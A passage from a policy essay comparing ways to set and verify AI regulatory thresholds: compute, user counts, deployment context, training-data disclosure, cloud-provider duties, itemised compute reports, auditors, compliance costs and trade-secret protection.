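In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) suggest basing thresholds on the number of users instead of compute. They argue that compute thresholds make companies and officials focus on the calculation instead of the risk, and that the number of people exposed is easier to measure and harder to manipulate. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, but are not responsible for its conclusions.) However, a company learns how many users it has only after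 release, and the developer of an openly published model may never learn. Hosting companies could supply part of the figure, since Microsoft's catalogue alone hosts more than 1,700 models for business customers.

### Context and training data

A small model can do serious harm if a hospital relies on it for patients unlike those in its training data. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, give the example of a model trained mainly on English-language medical texts from North American hospitals and then used on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. They would base safeguards on a model's intended use and on whether its training data suits that use. Developers would disclose which subjects the data covers, where it came from, how they selected it, how old it is, and how the model scores on standard measures of bias.

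These disclosures would help a hospital more than a compute total would. But they require the records that companies are most likely to lack, and an outsider could not confirm the disclosures without access to the data. Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that developers may fear leaks and lawsuits, and propose starting with voluntary ratings like those for video games. A company with poor records could stay out of a voluntary scheme.

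A rule based only on use requires simpler information, since an employer normally knows whether it uses software to sort job applications. But it is hard to decide which uses to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that defined a covered decision so broadly that a business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media. The business could also have had to answer technical questions about a system it had bought rather than built. New York City's narrower law on hiring software covers too little, because employers can decide for themselves that it does not apply to them.

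### Duties on cloud companies

Heim and colleagues would place some duties on the cloud companies that rent out computing power, but only for customers whose usage suggests that they could develop or run the most advanced models. A cloud company could make know-your-customer checks, keep usage records and verify a developer's figures. This is the only proposal here that creates a second set of records outside the developer, so it would help even if the developer had kept none.

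Duties on cloud companies would help least with developers that run their own data centres, such as Google, which is itself a cloud company. For inference, *Beyond Training* warns that customers making huge numbers of small requests are harder to track than those renting a cluster for months. Cloud companies also cannot decide which operations count towards a model's total, so these duties would support a compute threshold but not replace it.

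### Itemised reports and outside auditors

Better records would help under any of these rules. A common accounting standard, such as one based on the seven principles of Casper and colleagues, would settle which operations to count, but it could not replace logs that a company never kept. The standard would be most useful if several jurisdictions adopted it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states with the same threshold might otherwise count differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

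An itemised report breaks total compute down by stage of training. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, follows the EU's hardware method and lists the inputs for each stage. Training the larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. Its developers calculated this using utilisation rates measured at each stage of training the smaller model, including 85% for further pre-training on long texts. If they had assumed 30% utilisation throughout, they would have reported less than half as many operations.

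That 85% is well above the usual range of 20% to 60%, so an auditor would want to see how the developers measured it. A single total would have hidden the unusual figure. The figure makes no legal difference here, since the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 operations even at full speed. But for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10^25, the same mistaken assumption of 30% would give 5 × 10^24 and hide that the model had crossed the EU's threshold.

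Someone independent also has to compare the report with the logs. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor who only tests a model for dangerous behaviour would not find a missing training stage, so the audit would have to explicitly cover compute and data records.

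Another option is a self-regulatory organisation like those in finance, whose rules are legally binding on members. Lawfare, a legal publication, has published an outline of one for AI, with a government supervisor and appeals to the federal courts. Engineers from the industry could update counting rules faster than a legislature could. One of the main objections is that they might write rules that favour their employers.

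### What compliance would cost

Published cost estimates are poor guides to the price of better records. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, collected several for the Commerce Department's proposed rule on quarterly compute reports, which never took effect:

| Source | Estimate for each company | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 333 hours a year | 5,000 hours in total, divided by Rinehart among the maximum of 15 companies |
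| Head of a cryptocurrency payments firm | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | Personal estimate given to a trade publication |
| Claude | 1,140 hours in the first year | Chatbot asked to act as a compliance officer |
| Grok | 380 hours in the first year | Same |
| ChatGPT | 280 hours in the first year | Same |

A Californian study that Rinehart also uses gives lawyers' wages as $100.61 an hour. At that rate, 333 hours would cost about $33,500, and the payments firm's lowest estimate is 17 times that. Industry groups also told the department that its figure was too low. They may have been right, but they had an interest in a high figure. Rinehart, who calls all the estimates "heroic", concludes from the chatbots' answers that officials systematically underestimate costs. The evidence for this rule is weak, because one answer was below the official figure and another was close to it.

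Official estimates have also been unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. None of the figures for the compute rule comes from a company that had complied, and none separates the cost of filing a report from the cost of creating the records it requires.

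Even so, the highest dollar estimate is less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run, so cost is a weak argument against compute reports from the largest developers. For smaller companies and for data, the closest figure is California's estimate that a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours, or $6,768, in the first year. Rinehart calculates that a firm without its own specialists might pay consultants $17,760 for the same work. Tracing years of undocumented data could cost far more than either.

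### Trade secrets and small firms

Itemised reports would reveal more than a single total, and could show competitors how a developer divides its compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, which few companies disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests publishing what competitors already know and giving sensitive details only to the government, if it can keep them secure. An auditor could also inspect the most sensitive logs at the company and report only whether the total was right, so that no official would hold a copy.

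Data records carry a different risk for the company, because a list of sources may contain trade secrets and may also help copyright holders sue. Confidential reporting keeps trade secrets from competitors, but lawmakers have to decide separately whether it should also keep evidence from people whose work the company used.

Rules can protect small firms by requiring less of them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would vary its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A regulator could also ask developers far below the compute threshold only for their chip bills, and those closer to it for a log of the compute used at every stage. This approach would not work for data, because even a very small dataset can contain a pirated book or a patient's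 medical records.
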